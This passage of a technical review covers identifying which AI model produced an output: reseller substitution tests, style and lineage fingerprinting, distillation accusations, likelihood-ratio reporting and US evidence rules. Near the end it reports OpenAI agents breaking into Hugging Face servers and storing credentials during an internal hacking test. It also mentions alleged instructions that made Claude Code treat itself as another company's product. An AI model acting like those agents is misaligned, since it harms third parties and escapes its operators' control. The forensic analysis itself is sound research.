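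These matches are better evidence that the resellers weren't serving the advertised model than that they were serving the one LLMmap matched. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5. When the researchers tested the official services, each model's distance from its own entry was between 11.8 and 20.0. Both GLM matches were therefore worse than every genuine match, and a method with a rejection threshold might have returned "none of these".

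The services' performance also casts doubt on the GLM label. Their accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. A model with nine billion parameters is unlikely to come that close, even though Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can resemble the advertised model on standard tests. It seems more plausible that the services used a stronger model missing from the library, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings.

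To check LLMmap's error rates, the researchers set up three services that ran the model they advertised and three that ran a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged services running the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. All three substitutes were in the library, so these rates don't show how LLMmap handles a substitute outside it. The researchers caution that even a specific match "supports but does not prove backend identity".

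They also used a statistical test that checks whether a service's outputs follow the same distribution as the official model's. The test doesn't need a list of alternative models, and it doesn't identify which one produced the outputs. In the controlled experiment, it wrongly flagged honest services about 5% of the time and missed 19% of substitutions.

Passing an identity test doesn't guarantee that a service is unchanged. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official service. The resellers may have reduced how much the model reasons before answering.

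### When a conversation changes hands

A reseller could also use the real model for the start of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. Users resend the whole conversation with each new message, so the later turns cost the most. Tian (2026) calculated in *Contagious Fingerprints* that switching models halfway through an eight-turn conversation would cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

The switch also makes the substitute harder to detect. Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their replies and set a threshold for deciding that a reply did not come from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The classifier caught 97% of replies by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. For MiniMax M3, which was not in the classifier's training data,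 it fell from 97% to 55%.

The substitute appears to pick up the style of the earlier replies. When Tian had another model paraphrase them, much of the effect disappeared. When Tian rewrote them in a third model's style, the substitute's next reply moved towards that third model instead. Copying doesn't explain this, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in DeepSeek's replies also appeared earlier in the conversation.

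An honest service can fail a test because a long conversation changes how a model answers. Gemma-3-27B picked 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in new conversations, but late in a long conversation it picked 7 in 77% of cases. Tian used random-number answers from new conversations to set a threshold that would flag about 5% of them. In long conversations, the same threshold flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time. The distribution test that Zhang and colleagues used also performed poorly when its references came from new conversations, rejecting the genuine model in at least 55% of trials for all nine models.

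Factual questions worked better. *KBF* (2026) proposes testing a model on facts near the limit of what it knows. Tian's simplified version of this method flagged 3% of honest sessions and 97% of those in which a substitute had taken over. However, the method needs facts on which the model answers consistently, and Tian found only six such facts for one model, OLMo.

### Lineup's rank test

Both failures occur because the disputed reply comes from a long conversation and the reference answers do not. Tian's own test, Lineup, removes this difference. The investigator sends the conversation up to the disputed reply to the official model several times, then checks where the reseller's reply ranks among the official ones.

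To rank the replies, Lineup needs a score s for how much each one resembles the claimed model's writing. If y is the reseller's reply and there are m official replies, it calculates

u = [number of official replies scoring below s(y) + V × (number scoring the same + 1)] / (m + 1),

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. The logic is that of the rank test for a single candidate: if the reseller really uses the official model with the same settings, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A low value means the reply looks less like the claimed model than the official replies do.

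With four official replies, a reply that ranks last gives a u between 0 and 0.2. This falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time, so a single turn can't reliably expose a substitute. Lineup therefore combines k turns:

X = −2 Σ ln u, with the sum running over the k turns.

With four turns, X exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time if the service is honest, so Lineup rejects the claim above that value. If the reply ranks last on all four turns and V is 0.5 each time, each u is 0.1 and X is 18.4, so Lineup rejects the claim. If the reply ranks last on two turns and in the middle on the other two, with u at 0.5, X is 12.0 and Lineup does not reject the claim.

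Tian tested Lineup on Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, using four official replies for each of four turns. Lineup wrongly rejected 9 of 160 sessions with no substitution. This false-positive rate of 5.6% is close to the intended 5%, but with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9.4%. Lineup detected 81% of the sessions in which a substitute had taken over. It cost about $0.45 per session for Sonnet.

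The official replies must be collected at about the same time as the replies under test, because companies change their services. In an earlier trial, Tian collected the official replies two to four days later, and Lineup rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Applying Lineup to an old transcript could therefore lead to a false accusation.

Lineup can reject a claim without knowing anything about the substitute, but a rejection shows only that the model is not the one claimed. To conclude that the source is none of the 20 models in a library, an investigator would have to run Lineup against each one, which takes 320 official replies for four-turn conversations, and a single missed detection would leave a false match. Longer conversations should help, since in Tian's tests on open models the detection rate reached 100% after eight turns with the better scores. The investigator would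 still need access to every candidate, so a company's unreleased models couldn't be tested this way.

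## Telling a new model from a relative or copy of a known one

Rejection is hardest when the true source is missing from the library but a relative of it is present. Fine-tuned image generators, for example, were usually not rejected when their siblings were known. In Shetty and colleagues' test on books, six of the ten models had a sibling among the other nine (two each from GPT, Gemini and Qwen3). The scores for unseen models are averaged over all ten, so they don't show how much harder these six were to reject than the four without siblings.

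The correct attribution depends on how the source is related to the known model. If the source is a new version from the same developer, as GLM-5.3-Flash was when only GLM-5.3 was known, the investigator should name the developer and family and say that the version is not in the library. If someone else fine-tuned the known model, as Harvey did with Kimi K3 to make Tenet, the family is still correct, but naming only the original developer leaves out who fine-tuned it.

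A distilled model learns from text written by another model (the teacher) and inherits none of the teacher's weights. For example, TeichAI, a publisher on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, offers a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained on outputs of GPT-5.2. Its text may read like GPT's, but it is a Qwen model that TeichAI trained further, so attributing it to OpenAI would be wrong.

### How ATLAS compares families

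Many classifiers learn directly which features separate the candidates. ATLAS (Ko et al., October 2026) instead learns how each family writes and compares how probable the disputed text would be under each.

The method starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose weights stay fixed. For each family, it trains a small add-on that makes Qwen2.5 better at predicting that family's texts. The investigator then runs the disputed text through the model once with each add-on and records the probability of every token.

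The obvious next step is to multiply the probabilities and pick the family with the highest product, but then a single odd token can decide the result. ATLAS limits this by scoring each family k at each token:

r(k) = Π min(p(k) / p(j), 1), with the product running over all other families j,

where p(k) is the probability of the token with family k's add-on. The score is 1 if no other family gave the token a higher probability, and it can't fall below 0. ATLAS averages the scores over the text and picks the family with the highest average.

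Suppose a text has seven tokens. Family A gives six of them twice the probability that family B does, but B gives the seventh 100 times the probability that A does. Multiplying favours B by 100 to 64. Under ATLAS's formula, A scores (6 × 1 + 0.01)/7, or 0.86, and B scores (6 × 0.5 + 1)/7, or 0.57. (ATLAS also averages in three softer versions of the formula, which give the same winner here.)

Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested it on three later versions of each. The texts were 90 to 220 words long. For new topic areas, the researchers used patents and forum questions and gave the models different instructions.

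| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic areas and versions | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| New topic areas | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| New model versions | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| New topic areas and versions | 74.27% | 65.27% |

An accuracy of 74.27% is good for such short texts, since guessing would be right 20% of the time. It is also nine percentage points above the next best method. But a new model version lowers accuracy far more than a new topic does, and accuracy kept falling as the versions got further from the one used in training.

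The errors were also mostly misattributions to Claude. When both topic and version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude. It recognised more than 92% of Claude's texts, but because the test had equal numbers of texts from each family, an answer of "Claude" was right at most 57% of the time.

### Recognising the teacher of a distilled model

In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then applied it to six public models, each distilled from one of these families. Each model wrote about 2,000 texts. For all six, ATLAS attributed the largest share of the texts to the correct teacher, a result that picking a family at random for each model would produce once in 729 tries. The correct teacher's share ranged from 63.3% for a Gemini student to 93.6% for TeichAI's GPT student.

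The two GPT students had different base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but ATLAS attributed most of their texts to GPT. It had therefore detected the teacher's habits in both. This is useful to someone who already knows which model wrote the texts and wants to find its teacher, but it is a wrong attribution for an investigator trying to identify the source of an anonymous text.

### What ATLAS does with an unfamiliar family

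The main form of ATLAS always picks one of its families, so it has no option for "none of these". The distillation experiment adds a rule that rejects a text if no add-on predicts it better than the unmodified Qwen2.5 does.

The table gives results for some of the models. GPT, Claude and Gemini were the only known families, so every model in the table is an unknown source.

| Model | Family most often named | Share of texts | Texts rejected |
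|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | Gemini | 43.7% | 74.6% |
| Falcon3 7B | GPT | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from GPT | GPT | 87.3% | 30.2% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | GPT | 72.6% | 1.5% |
| Grok-4.7 | GPT | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% | 0.1% |

The rule rejected most texts by two small models from 2024 and almost none by recent ones. One likely reason is that it compares the add-ons with Qwen2.5, which is also from 2024. The add-ons were trained on recent chatbots' answers to similar prompts, so they may predict almost any recent chatbot better than Qwen2.5 does alone. A threshold set on genuine GPT, Claude and Gemini texts might reject more, but Ko and colleagues don't report how often the rule rejects those texts, so its false rejection rate is unknown. They leave attributing texts to unseen families for future work.

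### Privately tuned models

*PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied text from fine-tuned models that only their makers have seen. It first showed that fine-tuning can hide a model from ordinary detectors. One detector's accuracy on Llama 2's text fell by 41% after the model was fine-tuned on 11.3 million tokens of paper abstracts.

A fine-tuned model's token choices usually stay close to its base model's, and PhantomHunter relies on this. It runs the text through three open base models (Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral), records the probability each gives to every token, and trains a neural network on these probabilities. The training texts came from the base models and from versions fine-tuned on some subjects, while the test texts came from versions fine-tuned on another subject.

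PhantomHunter could tell whether a human or an AI had written a text with average F1 scores of 96% to 97%. It was much worse at naming the base family, with average scores of 61% to 81% depending on the kind of text and fine-tuning. For one set of Llama fine-tunes, the score was only 48%.

These scores also assume that the base model is one of the three. The researchers tried adding an "others" category, but they trained and tested it on the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is a fourth known category and does not test whether PhantomHunter can reject text from an unfamiliar model. An investigator could use PhantomHunter to suggest that a private model descends from Llama, but not to conclude that it descends from none of the three.

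### Testing for shared lineage

With access to a running model, an investigator can test its descent directly. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random, unfinished snippets of text to the suspect, to its possible parent and to a set of unrelated "control" models. They then compute

μ = share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent give the same next token,

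and the same share μᵢ for the suspect and each control model i. The null hypothesis for each control is μ ≤ μᵢ, which means that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more than with that control. If the test rejects this for every control, the method concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent. A correction for multiple tests keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

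The method needs only the models' replies. In tests on more than 600 public models with up to 4 billion parameters, it found 80% to 90% of the true parents with 3,000 prompts, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct.

However, the 5% limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of prompts. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the suspect is more similar to one model than to the controls, but that similarity could have a cause other than descent. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 42% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. With 1,000 prompts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, which is too often to reject the null hypothesis. With 10,000 prompts, it would arise by chance only 0.2% of the time, so the suspect would be classed as a descendant, though the two models may only have learned from similar data. In the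 experiments, precision on one benchmark did fall, from 95% with 500 prompts to 92% with 2,000.

The controls matter even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55% on a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one. A medical model agrees more with another medical model than with general ones, so without medical controls the test can wrongly classify two unrelated medical models as related.

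A newer test looks for shared mistakes, much as scholars trace a manuscript's ancestry through copying errors. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong. It favors questions where the source model gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and where an unrelated model rarely picks that answer. The test then counts how often the suspect model makes the same mistakes.

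On 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma had an AUROC of 0.967. At a threshold that flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. It also kept working when the suspect model had a different system prompt or sampling settings.

Nikolić and colleagues' test did much worse in the same comparison, with an AUROC of 0.556, mostly because of the format of the prompts. When every model received plain, unfinished text, the test's AUROC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's. But many commercial services accept only chat messages, so an investigator can't always choose the format.

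Choosing Stemma's questions requires the source model's probabilities for each answer, which anyone can get if the model's weights are public. An outsider would probably need the developer's help to get them for Claude or GPT, and would certainly need it for an unreleased model.

In principle, either test could support "none of these" if the suspect matched no model in the library. But each added comparison would raise the chance of a false match. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% false-positive rate, comparing an unrelated model with 50 candidates would produce at least one false match 39% of the time. If the suspect's parent were in the library, Stemma would miss it about 12% of the time.

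Both tests check for descent through weights. In the Stemma experiments, a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs counted as a relative of Mistral only. The results therefore don't show whether a student model shares its teacher's mistakes, and a positive result is not evidence of distillation from another developer's model.

### Why resemblance does not prove distillation

Ko and colleagues' results show that a student model can sound like its teacher. The reverse inference, that a model learned from GPT because it sounds like GPT, is much weaker. ATLAS attributed 92.2% of Grok-4.7's texts to GPT, nearly the same share as for TeichAI's GPT student, but Grok has no publicly established teacher.

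Other causes could produce the same resemblance. The web now contains a lot of text by ChatGPT and Claude, and a developer that trains on web pages will pick some of it up without querying either model. Two developers may also use the same public training examples, or hire people with similar tastes to rate their models' answers. And a company can decide that users like dry wit and quiet endings and train its model to produce them.

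Even if a model did learn from Claude's outputs, it may have done so indirectly, through an open model that someone else had distilled from Claude. Resemblance between two models also doesn't show which one learned from the other, although their release dates may.

To judge how strongly a resemblance to GPT suggests distillation, an investigator needs to know how often models not distilled from GPT also sound like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models distilled from GPT sound mainly like GPT, and so do 60% of other recent models. The resemblance then multiplies the odds of distillation by only 1.5. Outsiders can't measure the second figure, because developers rarely disclose everything they trained on. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, the only comparison models without reported distillation from the three families were Granite and Falcon3, which are too old to represent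 current models.

A sudden change towards Claude's habits soon after a particular Claude release would be more informative than a general resemblance in style, because it would be harder to explain by web data that had built up over years. Kimi K3, which language models usually took for Claude, might be worth testing for such a change.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

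The allegations are mainly about requests and accounts. The agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among developers, and sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" to evade regional restrictions. They accuse MiniMax of inserting instructions to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treat itself as a MiniMax product. A provider could find much of this in its own records without comparing the models' writing.

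The public cannot check those records. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that the companies allegedly copied, but include no logs, account details or comparison of outputs. The DeepSeek entry also puts the distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later models, but then the stated period is wrong.

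Account records can show that someone collected millions of Claude's answers, and perhaps link the accounts to Moonshot, but they don't show what Moonshot did with the answers. The claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 requires evidence of that. The agencies may have such evidence from other sources, but they don't describe it.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. The spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, which is more a defence of the practice than a denial that it took place. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no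 evidence. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The style measurements do not confirm the agencies' distillation accusations. ATLAS attributed most of Kimi K2.6's and GLM-5.2's texts to Claude, but the agencies accuse both developers of distilling GPT as well as Claude, so a resemblance to GPT would have seemed to fit equally well. MiniMax is a slightly better test, because its entry lists Claude and Gemini models but no GPT. ATLAS attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, as the accusation would suggest, but 56.4% of those by the newer MiniMax-M3 to GPT.

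The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This could also provide better evidence of distillation. If a company kept a record of its alterations and a Chinese model later repeated them, shared web data or a similar prose style would be unlikely to explain the match.

### "Same family", "trained on" or "same model"

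A finding about a related model should make only the claim that its evidence can support.

| Evidence | "Same family" | "Trained on its outputs" | "Same model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar writing style | Weak support | Weak support | No |
| Positive lineage test | Good support, with suitable controls | No | No |
| Provider's account records | No | Shows collection, but not training | No |
| Repeats a provider's planted alterations | No | Strong support | No |
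| Passes a rank test such as Lineup on many replies | Good support | No | Some support, since a close copy could also pass |
| Identical weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Evidence about style and lineage is most useful in combination. An investigator who had only an anonymous text by TeichAI's GPT student could report that the style is closest to GPT's, and that the source may be a GPT model or another model that writes like one. If the investigator also had access to the running model, a lineage test could link it to Qwen. The investigator could then describe the source as a Qwen model, possibly trained on GPT's outputs. That would be close to the truth, although neither test would identify TeichAI.

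## Turning a score into a finding

Error rates describe how often a test is wrong when the tester already knows the source. An investigator who gets the result "none of these" needs to know how likely it is that the source really is missing from the library. Bayes' rule gives this probability by combining the error rates with the base rate, which is the share of comparable cases in which the source is not in the library.

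### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is simplest in odds. A 10% chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the source is unknown) / P(result if the source is known).

The likelihood ratio for the answer "none of these" is the rate at which a test rejects unknown sources divided by the rate at which it wrongly rejects known ones. CAPTA, the multiple-choice test for agents, rejected 89.9% of unknown sources with 20 models in its library and a 5% target for false rejections. Dividing 89.9% by that target gives a likelihood ratio of about 18.

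Suppose an investigator runs this test in 10,000 cases, and the source is unknown in 1% of them. The test returns "none of these" for 90 of the 100 unknown sources, but also for 5% of the 9,900 known ones, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 "none of these" results are right, or about 15%. If the source were unknown in 10% of cases, about 67% would be right, and if it were unknown in 50%, about 95% would be.

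The chance that a rejected output came from an unknown source depends partly on how common unknown sources are. If a test rejects only 5% of known models' outputs, that chance is 95% only if about half of all sources are unknown. Inferring the 95% from the 5% alone is a common mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

Rejecting more unknown sources would hardly help. Even if the test rejected all of them, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 20, and "none of these" would be right 17% of the time at a base rate of 1%. Reducing false rejections helps much more. At CAPTA's 1% target for false rejections, the test rejected fewer unknown sources (79.7%), but its likelihood ratio was about 80 if it met that target. "None of these" would then be right about 45% of the time at the same base rate.

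### Naming an innocent developer

The 1% target has a cost, because the test then attributes more outputs from unknown sources to listed models.

If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs come from sources outside the list, a base rate of 10%, the test at the 5% target accepts 101 of them and 8,550 of the 9,000 outputs from listed sources. About 1% of the accepted outputs then come from outside the list. That share rises to about 10% if the method rejects only 3% of the outputs from unlisted sources, the rate Livne and colleagues found for DALL·E 3 images.

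The method accepts DALL·E 3's images about as often as those of known generators, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The probability that the source is on the list therefore stays at the base rate after a match, and the investigator has learned nothing about whether the source is on the list.

| Base rate of unknown sources | "None of these" is right | Named source is wrong because the true one is unlisted (89.9% rejected) | The same, if the method rejects only 3% |
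|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 51% |

Some of these errors still lead to the right developer, such as when the test attributes an unlisted Grok model's answers to a listed Grok model. But the table leaves out cases where the test confuses two listed models.

### Choosing a base rate

Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate at which the true source is missing from the library. Measuring it would take a large set of cases in which the true source was eventually revealed, and that is least likely to happen when the source is a private fine-tune or an internal model. The rate also rises as the library gets older and varies with the setting. A student's essay probably comes from a popular chatbot, while a well-funded attacker may have a private model.

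Earlier steps in the investigation also change the base rate of unknown sources. Suppose the source is unknown in 100 of 1,000 cases, and that watermarks and developers' logs settle 80% of the other 900 but none of the 100. The source is then unknown in 36% of the 280 cases left to compare with the library. An investigator who still used the original 10% would be too confident in a match and not confident enough in "none of these".

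A platform that tests thousands of outputs can estimate the base rate b from the share r that its method rejects:

b = (r − f) / (u − f),

where f is the false rejection rate and u the unknown-rejection rate. If the method rejects 13.5% of outputs, b is (13.5 − 5)/(89.9 − 5), or 10%. But if the method really catches only half of the unknown sources on that platform, the same calculation gives 19%. It would miss a source like DALL·E 3 completely.

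With a single case, the investigator can only give a range and explain it. Reporting the base rate at which the conclusion changes also helps. "None of these" is more likely right than wrong if b is above f/(f + u), which is 5.3% for CAPTA's rates, so readers only have to judge whether more than about one case in 19 involves an unknown source.

### How forensic examiners report a comparison

Many forensic laboratories avoid choosing a base rate. The examiner reports the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury, who have heard the other evidence, decide the prior odds.

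Some laboratories also translate the ratio into words. On a scale common in Europe, a ratio of 2 to 10 is weak support, 10 to 100 moderate, 100 to 1,000 moderately strong and 1,000 to 10,000 strong. CAPTA's "none of these" would be moderate support for an unknown source. The ratio should appear beside the words, because a conclusion with moderate support can still be probably wrong, as it is here at a base rate of 1%.

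A likelihood ratio can also use the score itself, which is more informative than whether it fell below the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has 1,000 outputs from known models and 1,000 from unknown sources. Just below the threshold are 20 known outputs and 40 unknown ones, so a score there has a ratio of only 2. Far below it are 2 known outputs and 600 unknown ones, a ratio of 300. Reporting 18 for every rejected output would greatly overstate the first case and understate the second. (The 300 is itself uncertain, because it rests on two outputs.)

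A likelihood ratio depends on the alternative source it considers, which forensic scientists call the problem of the relevant population. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 almost never attributed texts from Google or OpenAI models to Claude. If those models are the only alternatives, its answer "Claude" has a likelihood ratio of more than 100 in Claude's favour. But it also attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude, so if the alternative is Kimi K3, the ratio is at most about 1.1.

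Forensic speaker comparison has long had to allow for a missing source, because the voice on an intercepted call may belong to someone the police have never recorded. An examiner who uses likelihood ratios compares the call with one suspect's voice and estimates how often a different speaker would match equally well, rather than simply choosing the closest voice from a list. The other speakers should share the suspect's sex, language and accent, and the recordings should be of similar quality.

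In authorship studies, the "impostors" method similarly checks whether a disputed text is consistently closer to the candidate's writing than to that of many other writers. When the candidate is a language model, the impostors should include models that imitate it. New models can change this population within months, so it is much less stable than a population of human speakers.

Error rates can also differ between languages, even with the same candidates. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes an experiment in which the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek. Attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

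### Combining several results

If two results are independent, the investigator can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose an agent takes CAPTA's test twice and gets "none of these" both times. Each result has a likelihood ratio of about 18, and together they give about 323. At a base rate of 1%, the chance of an unknown source is 15% after the first result and 77% after the second.

But the two results may share a cause. For example, an agent running in OpenClaw would receive the security notice both times, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this notice changes some models' answers. Suppose a known model that has been rejected once has a 50% chance of being rejected again, instead of 5%, and an unknown source has a 95% chance. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The combined ratio is about 34, and the chance that the source is unknown is 26%.

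The same problem arises within one session, because CAPTA multiplies the probabilities of an agent's answers as if they were independent given the model. If unusual instructions shift many answers at once, asking more questions makes the mismatch look more convincing even though an unknown source is no more likely.

Matches can be misleading in the same way. If the method always rejects outputs from nine out of ten unknown models and never rejects outputs from the tenth, ten accepted outputs are no better than one at ruling out the tenth model.

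Human authorship cases have similar difficulties. According to Mikros, twelve items, including "clearly", "presumably" and "at any rate", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writing. If each appeared in a tenth of comparable essays (an invented figure), multiplying the twelve frequencies would imply that one essay in a trillion contained them all. But someone who writes "presumably" may be more likely to write "clearly". An examiner has to search comparable essays for the combination to find out how rare it is.

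Different methods can also make the same errors. Two style classifiers may both mistake Kimi K3's text for Claude's. A watermark test is less likely to repeat their errors, but a model distilled from Claude's watermarked text could pick up both Claude's style and a trace of the watermark, so both kinds of test could wrongly attribute its text to Claude.

It is best to treat a combination of methods as a single method and measure its error rates on held-out models. If nobody has done that, the investigator should rely on the method they chose in advance and report the other results separately, including any that disagree. Choosing the most favourable result afterwards would make the published error rate of the method behind it meaningless.

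### What a US court would ask

The US Federal Rules of Evidence have no rule specifically for AI output. If an expert witness relies on an attribution method, Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether the testimony is based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Mikros lists the factors that judges consider under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision: whether the method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards for its use, and how widely experts in the field accept it.

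Proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. In its May report, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In May 2026 it revised the text but decided not to publish it again until technology experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"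 the judiciary's AI rules project.

The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The questions for judges in the accompanying note would be just as useful when an expert testifies about attribution under the existing rule.

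One question is whether anyone has validated the method in circumstances similar to the case. For an agent that ran in OpenClaw, that means tests in OpenClaw, and for a compressed image, tests on compressed images. Another is whether the training data are representative, which in attribution also depends on which models are in the library. A judge should ask for both error rates and the list of held-out models.

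Other questions in the note are whether others can reproduce and audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. Yan and colleagues have put CAPTA's reference data online and promised to release the code. An answer from a commercial language model is harder to check because the company may later change or withdraw the model, so the investigator should save the exact prompt, model version and reply.

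Under the draft note, judges should usually exclude the evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert may overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing through validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. CAPTA's calculation is easy to explain to a jury, while evidence from a neural network that detects invisible image textures would depend much more on such studies.

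A separate draft, Rule 901(c), deals with possible deepfakes. A party claiming that AI fabricated a recording would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. In May the committee decided the change was not yet warranted. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge evidence as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged.

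Under this draft, a match with a known image or voice generator might support a claim of fabrication if the method rarely matched genuine recordings to a generator. A result of "none of these" would not show that a recording was genuine, because an unlisted generator could have made it. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested other signs of fabrication, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa notes that a person could see or hear at most two of Capra's eight signs in the recording.

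### A model finding

Suppose an agent visited a booking site on 1 December 2026 and answered 30 multiple-choice questions. An investigator using a test like CAPTA could report the result as follows. Everything in this example is invented except CAPTA's two overall error rates.

> The agent's answers do not match any of the 20 tested models closely enough to name a source. This result is about 18 times as likely if the source is outside the list of tested models as if it is on it, which is moderate support for an unlisted source. The annex lists the models, from nine developers, by exact version. The investigator tested each one in the same agent software and on the same booking task, but could not test two other possible sources because their developers had not released them. The investigator closed the list on 20 November 2026 and collected the reference answers over the next four days.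 Developers released three more models before the agent's visit, which the investigator has not tested. The threshold is set to reject 5% of sessions by listed models. In tests on five held-out models, the method rejected 89.9% of sessions overall and 62% for the model it rejected least often. Because the test covered only five models, up to 45% of similar models could still escape rejection more than half the time. The investigator estimates that the source is unlisted in 5% to 30% of comparable cases on this site. Using the overall error rates, the chance that this source is unlisted is between 49% and 89%. The source could still be a listed model whose instructions changed its answers, a newer version or private fine-tune of a listed model, an unreleased model, several models working together, or a person. The result does not identify a developer or rule out any developer on the list.

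If the test had named a model, the investigator would describe it as the closest match among the 20. The third part would then give the share of sessions from held-out models that the method wrongly accepted, which is 10.1% overall and 38% for the hardest model. In the fourth, the investigator would warn that the source could be an unlisted relative or imitator of the named model.

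## Assigning responsibility when no known developer can be named

A finding that none of the candidate models produced an output leaves a court or regulator with no developer to hold responsible, and a weak match may lead them to the wrong developer. In three prominent cases in 2026, outsiders learned which model had produced an AI's work only because the organisation that ran it told them.

### An attack by an unreleased model

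In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The company used the model GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the agents' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it still could not tell which model had powered the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned two possibilities: a commercial model whose user had bypassed its safeguards, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

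Neither was right. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The other was a research prototype, which OpenAI explained a week later it had never intended to release. Hugging Face could not have had reference outputs from the prototype.

OpenAI did not recognise its own models' work at first. According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to investigate one of the company's tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.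 Hugging Face's investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

The credentials, the account and the hostname connected the attack to OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI's records showed which models had been running there. None of this evidence came from the models' style or behaviour. Each company held part of it, and the connection became clear when they compared what they had.

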